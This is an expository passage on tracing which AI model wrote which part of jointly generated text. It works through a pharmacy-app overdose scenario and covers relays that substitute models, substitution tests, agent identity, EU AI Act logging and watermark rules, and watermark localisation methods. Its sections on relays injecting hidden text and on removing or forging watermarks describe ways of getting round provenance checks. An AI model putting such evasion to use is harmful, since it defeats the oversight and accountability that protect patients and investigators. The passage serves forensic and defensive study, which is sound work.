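Better-known models are affected too. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked factual questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-priced relays gave measurably different answers from the official ones for at least one model, as did two of the ten with normal or higher prices. The sample was small and not random, and the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven results changed.

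Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official connection did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added hidden text or counted tokens differently. If the relays did add text, X's model might have followed instructions that are missing from the pharmacy company's log.

### Testing whether an API serves the claimed model

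A customer can test whether a provider has substituted another model by comparing the service's answers with those of the real model. But an honest provider may change its settings, and the same model then answers differently. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six existing tests on a service that really was running Qwen3.5-27B. When the service switched off the model's reasoning mode, three of the tests wrongly indicated a substitution every time.

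More data can increase false accusations. When Lu and colleagues first compared services with a single standard configuration, quadrupling the amount of testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. The extra data made it easier to detect a real difference, but that difference came from the settings, not the model.

Lu and colleagues' own method, CertClaim, runs coding tasks in each configuration that the provider is allowed to use, and rejects the provider's claim only if none of them can explain the results. Across 18 experimental settings, it stayed within its 5% limit for false accusations, allowing for sampling error. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest services, it caught 97% of substitutes on average. It did worst on models that blend the weights of the claimed model with those of a close relative. CertClaim was designed for coding services, so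 a pharmacy company would need to develop and check a version for medical answers.

Results from earlier tests need care for the same reason. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a test based on which tools a model chooses detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models examined. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt that test from its description, it wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in their standard configuration, an error rate that would make it of little use as evidence even if it caught every substitution.

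Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls it "dilution" and notes that it can come from a configuration error as well as from cost-cutting or deception. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The method adjusts for differences that affect all answers, such as the temperature setting, then counts the answers that remain very unusual. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in fees. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services.

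In one of the other settings, however, the substitute was an older Qwen model on its developer's own platform. The test never detected that model when it wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so a customer can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these tests can establish which model wrote a particular answer. Suppose a test shows that a relay replaces X's model in one request out of ten. Without further evidence, there is still a 90% chance that X's model wrote the answer about eight tablets. The result is a good reason to stop using the relay, but it is weak evidence that X was not responsible for that answer.

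Signatures could settle more if they cover the right information. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider signs the actions an AI agent asks for, such as running a command. The scheme leaves ordinary prose and the model's identity unsigned, so a relay could still change "four" to "eight" in an answer to a patient. The protocol in *AEX* (2026) attaches a signed statement that ties a request to its output, and it distinguishes rewriting the customer has accepted from unauthorised changes. That would suit the pharmacy company, which wants Y, but not a relay, to edit the draft. Even then, a provider could secretly run a cheaper model and sign its output under the expensive model's name.

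### Identifying the agent behind a call

A log may also fail to show who made a call. Companies usually identify themselves to a vendor with a secret key, and several agents may share one. If the pharmacy company's drafting agent and its customer service agent use the same key, X's log won't show which of them made a call. OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, but an agent can record any values there without proving that they're correct.

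The US standards agency NIST has begun to work on this problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks what data an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last for one task or permanently, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The consultation also covers auditing and non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot later deny an action it took (NIST, 2026).

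The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) added design principles. But NCCoE was still asking for comments in November, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered no final guidance. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) For now, the pharmacy company can give each of its agents a separate key and ask its vendors to record which key made each call.

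### What the law requires and how long to keep the logs

Ojewale and colleagues point to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act as one reason to keep an audit trail. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and its deployer to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially those on data protection, provide otherwise.

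Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. If the dosage advice makes the pharmacy app a medical device that needs outside certification, the later date probably applies. Article 12 does not apply to apps outside the high-risk categories.

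Even where Article 12 applies, it may not require the record an investigator needs. It specifies what the record must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The pharmacy company could probably comply without recording which model wrote each span or which words Y deleted.

Privacy is a stronger objection than storage to keeping more data, because the log would contain thousands of patients' questions about their illnesses and medicines. If the app answers 10,000 questions a day with three calls each, and each record takes up 10 kilobytes, the log grows by only about 300 megabytes a day.

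Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata rather than full text where possible, and removing personal details. For jointly generated text, that advice has a serious drawback. Investigators could use a log with only hashes to prove that Y changed the draft, but not that it removed a warning. Careless redaction could do similar damage. Investigators don't need the patient's name, but they do need to know that the patient took another medicine, because that is why the warning mattered.

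A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the text on schedule, or when a patient has a right to have it deleted, without breaking the chain. The company should add a secret random value to each text before hashing it. Otherwise, someone with access to the chain could guess a short question, hash the guess and check whether it matches. Six months is a sensible minimum for keeping the text, but the company should keep any answer that is part of a complaint or an incident for longer.

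Vendors also have trade secrets, such as hidden instructions and details of their models. To protect these, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. X would keep its full record and give the pharmacy company a signed reference to it, along with the model version and hashes of the relevant files. An auditor could then confirm that the two companies' records belong together without reading X's secrets, and a court could still order X to disclose the full record. But the pointer is useless once X deletes the record, so the pharmacy company should agree on a retention period with X before releasing the app.

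## Using watermarks to tell which model wrote each segment

If the pharmacy company has lost its log, or a relay changed the draft before the company recorded it, the answer may still contain evidence of its origin. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can test for. Google watermarks text from Gemini, and Anthropic has begun watermarking text from newly launched Claude models, as Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*.

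Suppose vendor X also watermarks its drafts. After the overdose, X could test the sentence about eight tablets with its own key. The test would be harder because the sentence is short and predictable, and another vendor's model has since processed it.

### How a key marks a text

A watermarked model chooses each token by a calculation instead of the usual random draw. A formula combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them.

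The best-studied way of using these numbers is the Gumbel-max rule. Call a token's probability *P* and its number *U*. The model picks the token with the largest value of

ln(*U*) / *P*.

Suppose X's model has written "Adults may take up to" and gives "four" a probability of 0.6 and "eight" a probability of 0.4. The key and the preceding words produce the numbers 0.5 for "four" and 0.7 for "eight". Dividing the natural logarithm of each number by the word's probability gives ln(0.5)/0.6 = −1.16 for "four" and ln(0.7)/0.4 = −0.89 for "eight". The model writes "eight" because it has the higher value.

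Over many different contexts, this rule makes no token more or less likely than before. If *U* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −ln(*U*)/*P* follows an exponential distribution with rate *P*. The chance that a given token has the smallest of these values is exactly its *P*. "Eight" would still be chosen 40% of the time, so X couldn't blame the watermark for the wrong dose.

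To test a text, a detector recalculates the number assigned to each token, which is the token's score. This requires the key and the text, but not the model or the patient's question. If a person or another model wrote the text, the words don't depend on the key, so the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In marked text the scores are skewed towards 1, because a token with a high number is more likely to be chosen. For a token that the model chose with probability *p*, the chance that its score is at most *x* is *x*^(1/*p*).

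| Probability the model gave the token | Average score | Chance of a score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text, any probability | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |

The table shows why predictable text gives little evidence of which model wrote it. If a model is almost certain of the next word, it will choose that word whatever the word's number is, so the score tells us almost nothing. The most important words in a medical answer are often this predictable. If X's model had been 90% sure of "eight", that word's score would have been nearly useless as evidence.

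The temperature setting, which controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, has a large effect on the watermark's strength. In *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) marked text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. At a temperature of 0.8, 32.5% of the marked tokens scored above 0.95. At 1.2, the figure was 64.1%, because the typical chosen token was much less probable. A pharmacy company that wants sober, repeatable answers would choose a low temperature, which weakens the watermark.

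The dosage answer is also very short. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, each number depended on the five preceding tokens. With that setting, a detector that has only the answer can't score the first five words, "Adults may take up to", because the tokens before them are missing. It can score only "eight tablets a day" and the full stop.

Repetition reduces the evidence further. When the same word follows the same few words twice, the key produces the same number twice, so a well-designed detector counts it only once. A leaflet that contains "tablets a day" thirty times therefore provides less evidence than its length suggests.

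Exact copying leaves this kind of watermark intact. The scores depend only on the key and the words, so if Y's model repeats X's sentence, X's key gives the same scores. Y's watermark would hardly show, because a model copying a sentence usually assigns almost all the probability to one next word at each step. A detector would then attribute the sentence to X, which is also the sensible convention for copied words.

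Paraphrase has the opposite effect. If Y had reworded the draft, the new wording would match Y's key and little of it would match X's, even though the false number came from X. The advice to ask a pharmacist has no scores because it was deleted.

### Finding where one key's text begins and ends

Testing a whole document can show that it contains watermarked text, but not where. Kodama, Diwan and colleagues (2025) warn in *SimKey* that harmful words appended to a watermarked text can inherit its watermark. An investigator therefore wants to know which passages match the watermark key.

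The scores vary around 0.5 in unmarked passages and rise in marked ones. Statisticians call the places where a series shifts like this "change points", and they have long had methods for finding them. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) applies these methods to watermarks, building on a framework from 2024.

The method moves a 20-token window along the text. At each position, it compares the real key with 99 random ones and calculates how often a random key fits the words at least as well. The result is a p-value, which tends to be close to 0 in watermarked passages and can be anything from 0 to 1 elsewhere.

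The method then compares the p-values on either side of every possible split in the text. It picks the split where they differ most and checks whether a difference that large could be due to chance. Because neighbouring windows share words, this check reshuffles whole blocks of p-values rather than single ones. The search then continues within smaller parts of the text so that it can find several passages.

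Li and colleagues also give surprising words more influence. A token with probability *p* gets the weight (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 9 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. Calculating the weights requires a model that can estimate the probabilities, but not the original prompt, because the preceding words are a good enough substitute. On 500-token texts with up to four change points, the weighted version found the boundaries more accurately than the unweighted one in every setting.

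Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, treat each marked passage as one temporary rise in score instead of two separate changes. Their method, WISER, divides the text into blocks, typically about as long as the square root of the text's length, so 2,500 tokens become 50 blocks of 50. It then keeps the blocks with unusually high total scores, drops groups of blocks that are too short to be credible, and widens the remaining groups slightly.

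To find the exact ends of a passage, WISER chooses the interval that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*X* − *μ* − *b*), over all tokens outside the interval.

Here *X* is a token's score after a simple transformation, *μ* is its average in unmarked text, and *b* is a small positive allowance. An unmarked token outside the interval lowers the sum on average, and a marked one raises it. The sum is therefore larger if the interval is too short and leaves marked tokens outside, or if it is too long and includes unmarked tokens that would have lowered the sum.

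Bonnerjee and colleagues compared WISER with three earlier methods on 2,500-token texts, each with five watermarked passages. They scored each method on how closely the passages it reported overlapped the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. Across six language models, WISER averaged between 0.94 and 0.97. Aligator scored 0.65 to 0.87 and reported many passages that did not exist. WaterSeeker scored 0.47 to 0.52, and SeedBS-NOT, the 2024 method that Li and colleagues build on, scored 0.38 to 0.46.

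WISER may miss a passage shorter than its blocks, or merge two passages separated by a short gap. In a simulation with three watermarked passages, the chance of finding all three rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the gaps grew to about the square root of the text's length. These methods suit a research report of several pages, but the dosage answer, at about ten tokens, is far too short for them.

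Editing can cause a different problem by leaving marked words scattered through a text instead of in long passages. If each number depends on the five preceding tokens, replacing one token also spoils the scores of the next five. Blanchet and colleagues designed a method called SPOT for such texts. It picks out words with extremely high scores and estimates how many of them scored that high by chance.

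Suppose that half of a 1,000-word text has lost its mark and that 50 words score above 0.99. About 1% of the 500 unmarked words, or five words, should score that high by chance, so about 10% of the 50 are probably false discoveries. SPOT raises the cut-off if that share is too high, and lowers it to find more marked words if the share is lower than it needs to be.

They also prove that locating marked words is harder than detecting that some exist. Their model describes a text of *n* tokens with three exponents. The fraction of tokens that keep their mark is about *n*^(−*r*), the probability left over for tokens other than the favourite is about *n*^(−*q*), and the number of rare alternatives is about *n*^*a*. As texts grow longer, reliable detection is possible when

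*r* + *q* < 1 and 2*r* + *q* − *a* < 1.

Finding even one marked word reliably requires

*r* + *q* < 1 and *r* < *a*.

With *r* = 0.55, *q* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, a text meets the first pair of conditions but not the second. A detector could establish that X's watermark is present somewhere in the text, but could not confidently identify any particular word as carrying it.

In this model, a rule that judges each word by its own score alone can never sort every word correctly into marked and unmarked. Many marked words were predictable and have ordinary scores, so a rule that flags them all must also flag many unmarked ones. If marked words occur in runs, a detector can do better by also looking at neighbouring words.

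Each of these methods checks for only one key. Li and colleagues leave for future work texts written by several models with different watermarking methods, where each model has its own keys, p-values and change points. An investigator who wants to know whether model X or model Y wrote a sentence faces this problem.

### Testing many keys

With several keys, an investigator could score each word under every key and report the key with the highest score, provided it exceeds 0.95. With one key, this rule wrongly labels 5% of unmarked words. With *K* keys, an unmarked word has *K* chances to score above 0.95 by luck, and the false alarm rate is

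1 − 0.95^*K*.

The chance that a human-written word is wrongly matched to at least one key is 9.8% with two keys, 18.5% with four and 80.6% with 32. An investigator who tested each word of a human-written letter against 32 keys would therefore attribute about four words in five to a model.

Raising the cut-off brings the rate back to 5%, but the test then identifies far fewer marked words. With 32 keys, a word has to score above 0.9984. The correct key must also give it a higher score than the 31 others, any of which may score it highly by chance. Suppose the model gave each word it chose a probability of one in four. A test with only the correct key would then recognise 18.5% of the marked words, whereas the corrected test with 32 keys would label only 0.6% of them correctly.

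Zhou and colleagues derive a rule for deciding which key, if any, marked a word. For each key, the rule starts with the prior probability that the key is the right one if the word is marked. It multiplies this by how many times as common the word's score is in text marked with that key as in unmarked text. The rule reports the key with the largest product if that product exceeds a threshold, which is the same for all keys and keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. If the priors are right, no other rule with that false alarm rate correctly labels a larger share of marked words.

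In effect, the rule allocates most of the permitted false alarms to the likelier keys. Zhou and colleagues' earlier, simpler detector divides false alarms roughly in proportion to the priors. With two keys and priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the score must exceed 0.955 for the likely key and 0.995 for the unlikely one. With equal priors, the threshold for both would be about 0.975.

The priors come from the neighbouring words. A model usually writes several words in a row, so if the words on both sides of "eight" fit X's key, X probably wrote "eight" too. Zhou and colleagues' new detector, BLADE, assumes that each word is in one of *K* + 1 states, one for each key and one for unmarked text, and that a word is usually in the same state as the word before it. BLADE goes through the text forwards and backwards and combines the evidence from both directions into a prior for each word.

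When the detector sets a word's prior from its neighbours, it leaves out the word's own scores. If the word is unmarked, those scores are evenly spread whatever its neighbours look like, so a bad prior doesn't cause extra false alarms, though it does make the detector miss more marked words. This assumes that the neighbours contain no information about the word's own random numbers.

To determine how scores behave in watermarked text, BLADE also needs a sample of the probabilities that the model gave to its chosen tokens. The provider supplies this sample in advance. One sample is enough for all of a model's keys, because a key changes which tokens are chosen but not how probable they are.

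### How well the labels worked

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues built documents of about 400 tokens from text generated by OPT-1.3B. Each document alternated five unmarked passages of 40 tokens with four watermarked passages of 50 tokens, each marked with a different key. They then replaced some of the watermarked tokens with random ones. The detectors had to choose among up to 32 keys, only four of which had been used.

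These are the results with 32 keys and 20% of the marked tokens replaced:

| Method | Marked words with the correct label |
|---|---|
| Highest score, with the corrected cut-off | 14.7% |
| Simple count of high scores nearby | 25.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues' earlier detector | 31.5% |
| BLADE | 37.6% |
| Test with the correct key known in advance | 44.6% |

BLADE assigned the wrong key to 1.18% of the marked words, and its false alarm rate stayed close to 5%. Using the neighbours recovered about three quarters of the performance the simple method lost by not knowing the key. On unedited text, BLADE did almost as well as the test with the known key (44.3% compared with 44.4%).

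The percentages cover only words whose mark survived the editing. A word keeps its mark only if it and the five tokens before it are all unchanged. With one token in five replaced, the chance of this is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. BLADE therefore uses a surviving mark to correctly label only about one word in ten in the marked passages.

Small error rates can also produce many false alarms. In one document that Zhou and colleagues show, 42 words kept their mark. At the rates in the table, BLADE would label about 16 of them correctly, but it would also wrongly attach a key to about ten of the 200 words in the unmarked passages. A single labelled word is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator should look for a run of words with the same label.

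The layout of the test probably helped BLADE, because its settings assume that a passage lasts 50 tokens on average and every marked passage was 50 tokens long. Zhou and colleagues followed good practice by choosing the settings on separate documents and keeping them fixed. But neighbouring tokens would help the detector much less in text where two models alternate every few words.

All the keys in a document belonged to the same model, which is the experiment's most important limit for jointly generated text. Zhou and colleagues had in mind a provider that gives each user or product its own key, or uses one key for polishing a person's draft and another for writing from scratch. They repeated the test with three other models, one at a time, and BLADE again did best. The experiment shows that a detector can separate 32 keys of one provider, but it didn't test whether a detector can separate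 X's words from Y's.

The mathematical rule could in principle cover text from rival vendors' models, because it allows scores to behave differently under each key. In practice, whoever applied it would need every vendor's secret key and a sample of probabilities from every model. The vendors might also use different watermarking methods, whose scores a detector can't compare directly. Even if they used the same method, their models would probably divide text into tokens differently.

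### Models that divide text differently

A tokenizer is the software that divides text into tokens, and nearly every family of models has its own. Qwen2.5 treats "watermark" as a single token, while OPT divides it into "water" and "mark", and TinyLlama into "wat", "erm" and "ark". Even where two tokenizers divide text the same way, they number the tokens differently. "Model" is token 1614 for Qwen2.5 and 1566 for another model, Pythia.

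Most watermarks calculate their random numbers from the text's token numbers, so a detector with the right key but the wrong tokenizer produces numbers unrelated to the ones the model used. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, measured the effect on texts of about 200 tokens, with detectors set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake. With the wrong tokenizer, the detectors for two watermarking methods did no better than guessing. The share of marked texts detected fell from 100% to 0.6% for Google's SynthID, and from 99.6% to about 1.5% for KGW, an older method that makes a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary more likely at each step.

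An investigator could try every likely tokenizer, but as with testing many keys, each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. When Wang and Li tried six tokenizers, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to nearly 6%. Correcting for this makes each test stricter, and the search still fails if the right tokenizer isn't among the six.

Wang and Li's own method, ByteMark, avoids tokenizers by working with bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte, so "eight" is five bytes long for every model. The key and up to eight preceding bytes determine a number between 0 and 1 for each possible next byte. To choose each token, the model averages these numbers over the bytes of every candidate. It then makes the quarter of its vocabulary with the highest averages more likely and draws the next token as usual.

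The detector goes through the finished text byte by byte and calculates the same numbers. If *m* is how many different combinations of a byte and its context the text contains, and *u* is their average score, the test result is

*z* = √(12*m*) × (*u* − 0.5).

In unmarked text, *z* averages 0 and exceeds 2.3 about 1% of the time. ByteMark detected 99.5% of marked texts in the main test without any information about the model. It slowed writing by less than 3%.

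Short segments are still hard to detect. Marked text scored about 0.57 on average, so the 42 characters of the dosage answer would typically give a *z* of about 1.5, which is too low to count as a detection. A marked text needs about 100 characters to have an even chance of being detected.

ByteMark also changes what the model writes, which Gumbel-max does not do on average. At the strength used in the tests, it multiplies the odds of a favoured token over a token outside the favoured quarter by about 7.4. Suppose X's model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 and "eight", the wrong dose, 0.1. If the key favours "eight" but not "four", the chance of "eight" rises to 45%. If it favours "four" but not "eight", the chance of "eight" falls to 1.5%. Averaged over all cases, the chance of the wrong dose is roughly 15% instead of 10%. The vendor chose to add the watermark, so it would have difficulty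 arguing that no one was responsible for the extra errors. A weaker boost would cause fewer errors but make the watermark harder to detect.

### Text that passes from model to model

Wang and Li tested ByteMark on text written by several models, which had not been done with any of the methods above. Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OpenLLaMA took turns writing one text with the same key, each adding up to 100 tokens. ByteMark's signal stayed at about the same level throughout, with no visible change where one model took over from another. A KGW detector found the watermark only in the part written by the model whose tokenizer it was using.

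KGW's dependence on the tokenizer helps an investigator work out which model wrote which part of a text, although Wang and Li present it as a weakness, which it is for someone who only wants to know whether AI wrote the text. Running the KGW detector once with each tokenizer would have shown roughly where each model's part began and ended, whereas ByteMark's result doesn't show that three models were involved. This method fails when two models share a tokenizer, as models from one company often do.

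In a second experiment, three other models rewrote watermarked text. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen rewritten text above a randomly chosen human-written one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rewriting model | ByteMark, when the rewriting model adds the mark again | ByteMark, when it adds no mark | KGW, when it adds no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
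| DIPPER | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The strong results in the first column mostly reflect the new watermark that the rewriting model added. The other columns show how much of the original watermark survives, and in these ByteMark did worse than KGW with all three models. Using bytes solves the problem of different tokenizers but does not protect a watermark against rewriting.

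The main difficulty in the pharmacy case is the shared key. If X and Y both take part in the scheme, ByteMark can show that a participating model wrote a text, but not which one. If the app had given a long answer containing the wrong dose, the test would be positive whether Y copied X's text or rewrote every word. Sharing the key also increases the risk of a leak, which Wang and Li acknowledge would expose every participant's watermark.

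Giving each provider its own key would in principle solve this, since they could all still use the same byte-based method. But the detector would then have to choose among keys, which causes false alarms and lowers accuracy. BLADE's use of neighbouring words might reduce the loss of accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues designed it for Gumbel-max scores. Someone would have to adapt it to ByteMark's scores and test it on text by models from different companies.

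## Judging what a watermark or a style match proves

Zhou and colleagues gave their detector every key it needed, but someone investigating a real incident depends on which companies watermark their models' text, whether the watermark survived, and who those companies allow to test for it.

### Which companies mark their text

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic uses its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now watermark their text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or two related settings. A pharmacy company that lowers the temperature on one of these models could therefore lose the watermark without noticing.

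This is the position just after December 2, 2026, when an EU transition period for older systems ended:

| Company | Text it says it watermarks | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from the 19 listed models, worldwide | Approved bodies such as regulators, media and researchers, and some business customers |
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and the Gemini API | Nobody outside Google has a public tool |
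| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users, and API text if the customer switches the watermark on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on October 5. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it would reach EU users over the following weeks. A month later, *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) could not confirm that it had. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through the API get unmarked text by default. If vendor X were OpenAI, its text would carry the watermark only if the pharmacy company had switched it on before the overdose.

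It can be hard to find out whether a text should have a watermark. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent first told developers that text from the Gemini API had none, then checked with the team and corrected this. Another reply said that Google doesn't publish when each model began adding the watermark. If an investigator finds no watermark in an old Gemini answer, the model may not have been adding one yet.

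By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The list did not include xAI as of September 24, and Hamamoto found no public document describing a text watermark in its Grok models. Signing commits an organisation to the code but does not show that a particular answer carries a mark.

### What EU law requires for text

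Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. A provider that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

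The law is meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content. It doesn't require the mark to identify the model. If every vendor used the same ByteMark key, the watermark might serve the law's purpose well, but it would be useless for deciding between X and Y.

The code of practice, published in June 2026, is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign it can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires providers to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. One kind of mark is enough for text, because plain text can't carry the signed metadata that the code also requires for other content. The nine-word dosage answer is far below the threshold, so the code would not have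 required X to mark it.

Keeping an internal log of generated text is optional under the code. The law firm PLMJ notes that logging suits text better than fingerprinting does, though logging isn't sufficient by itself. A log would often be more useful to an investigator than a watermark. For example, X's log could show that its model wrote "eight" even though the sentence is too short for the watermark to show this.

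Providers must also forbid users to remove watermarks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. This ban may deter deliberate removal, but it can't preserve X's watermark when the app sends the draft to Y for rewriting. Requiring Y to keep the watermark would in effect forbid it to rewrite the text.

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. Freshfields lists several ways to do this, such as a standard connection that sends a text to the right detector, or one shared detector. An investigator would then not have to apply to each company in turn. But if a service ran every company's detector on each text, the chance of a false alarm would rise, as it does when an investigator tests many keys.

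The pharmacy company may have its own duties, since a business that builds an app on someone else's model can be a provider under the Act. Developers in the Google thread cite Commission guidelines that let such a business rely on the model's watermark, as long as a way to detect it is also available. This is a problem for anyone using Gemini, because Google offers no public tool for testing text.

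### What a detected watermark supports

Anthropic says that a positive result for its watermark means Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. The result can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and Claude's key can't identify text from another company's model. Anthropic also says the watermark doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

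In Microsoft's Critique mode, a GPT model writes a report and Claude revises it. If only Claude's text carries a watermark, a test of the finished report would point to Claude, even where a false claim came from the GPT draft. A translation by Claude would also carry its watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though all the claims came from the original.

A watermark also can't show which product a text came from. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer or a conversation. If the injured patient produced a printed answer with Claude's watermark, the pharmacy company could object that the patient had asked another app that uses Claude. The company's log might settle the dispute.

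The dosage answer is too short for any of these tests, so suppose the app produced a 600-word leaflet with the same wrong dose. Suppose also that X and Y each add a watermark with their own key, and that both detectors work perfectly.

| What happened | Watermark in the leaflet | Conclusion an investigator might wrongly draw |
|---|---|---|
| X wrote the leaflet and Y copied it | X's, with almost nothing from Y | Y never handled the text |
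| Y reworded everything X wrote | Y's | The wrong dose came from Y |
| Y deleted a warning and copied the rest | X's | The leaflet is complete |
| The company's own software changed "four" to "eight" | X's | X's model wrote the wrong dose |

Z leaves no watermark in any of these cases, whatever part its approval played in the overdose.

The last row shows why a strong result for a whole document can be weak evidence about one word. Changing "four" to "eight" barely affects the total score of a 600-word leaflet. The detector could show with near certainty that X's model wrote most of the text, and X could still truthfully say that its model didn't write the number that hurt the patient.

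X would probably run the test itself, although it has an interest in the result. It has good reason to keep the key secret, since anyone who can use it to detect a SynthID-style watermark can also use it to add one. The investigator can reduce the risk of bias by mixing the disputed leaflet with similar ones of known origin, some from X's model and some from elsewhere, without telling X which is which. The results for the known leaflets would show how often X's detector makes mistakes. This works only if X can't recognise the disputed leaflet from its own records or from news reports.

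### What a missing watermark supports

Rijo reports that in OpenAI's published tests of textGrain, a deployed watermark, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose its words. Medical instructions with exact doses and product names probably resemble mathematics more than psychology in this respect.

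Editing a text reduces detection more than shortness does. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from about 92% to about 66%, according to press reports that Hamamoto cites. Changing a quarter of the words cut it to 17%. A rewriting model in an ordinary product may well change more than a quarter.

On these figures, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. After a quarter of the words have changed, the detector flags 17% of watermarked texts and about 1% of unmarked ones, so a positive result is about 17 times as likely if the text once had a watermark. A negative result occurs with 83% of watermarked texts and about 99% of unmarked ones, so an investigator learns almost nothing from it. X can't clear itself by showing that its detector found no watermark in Y's version.

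Better engineering may slow the loss of watermarks but probably can't prevent it. Hamamoto describes a benchmark, *Mark My Words*, in which paraphrasing with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, removed even the most durable watermark more than 60% of the time. Hamamoto also cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that "strong" watermarks, which nobody can remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the text, are impossible under natural assumptions. The research mostly concerns people who want to hide their use of AI, but in a system like the pharmacy app, Y removes X's watermark in the course of its normal work, even if nobody wants to hide anything.

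### Forged watermarks

Someone could also imitate X's watermark to make X appear responsible for a text its model never wrote. In 2024, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an outsider could approximate a secret watermarking rule for less than $50 by studying a model's public output. Hamamoto points out that the same knowledge helps with both removing and forging a watermark. The 2024 attacks removed watermarks more than 80% of the time. These experiments came before the watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026, so their success rates may not apply to the new systems, but they are still a good reason not to treat a watermark as proof that X's model wrote a text.

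A watermark or style match can mislead even if nobody forged it. If a company trains its model on text from another company's watermarked model, the new model may pick up some of the watermark and the style. An investigator who finds a faint watermark should therefore ask what the other models in the system were trained on.

The most basic defence against forgery is secrecy. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* advises developers to give each model its own watermark settings and store them securely, because others might otherwise copy the watermark. Separate settings also mean that a leak from one model doesn't expose the others. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, but this needn't make forgery easy as long as its keys stay secret.

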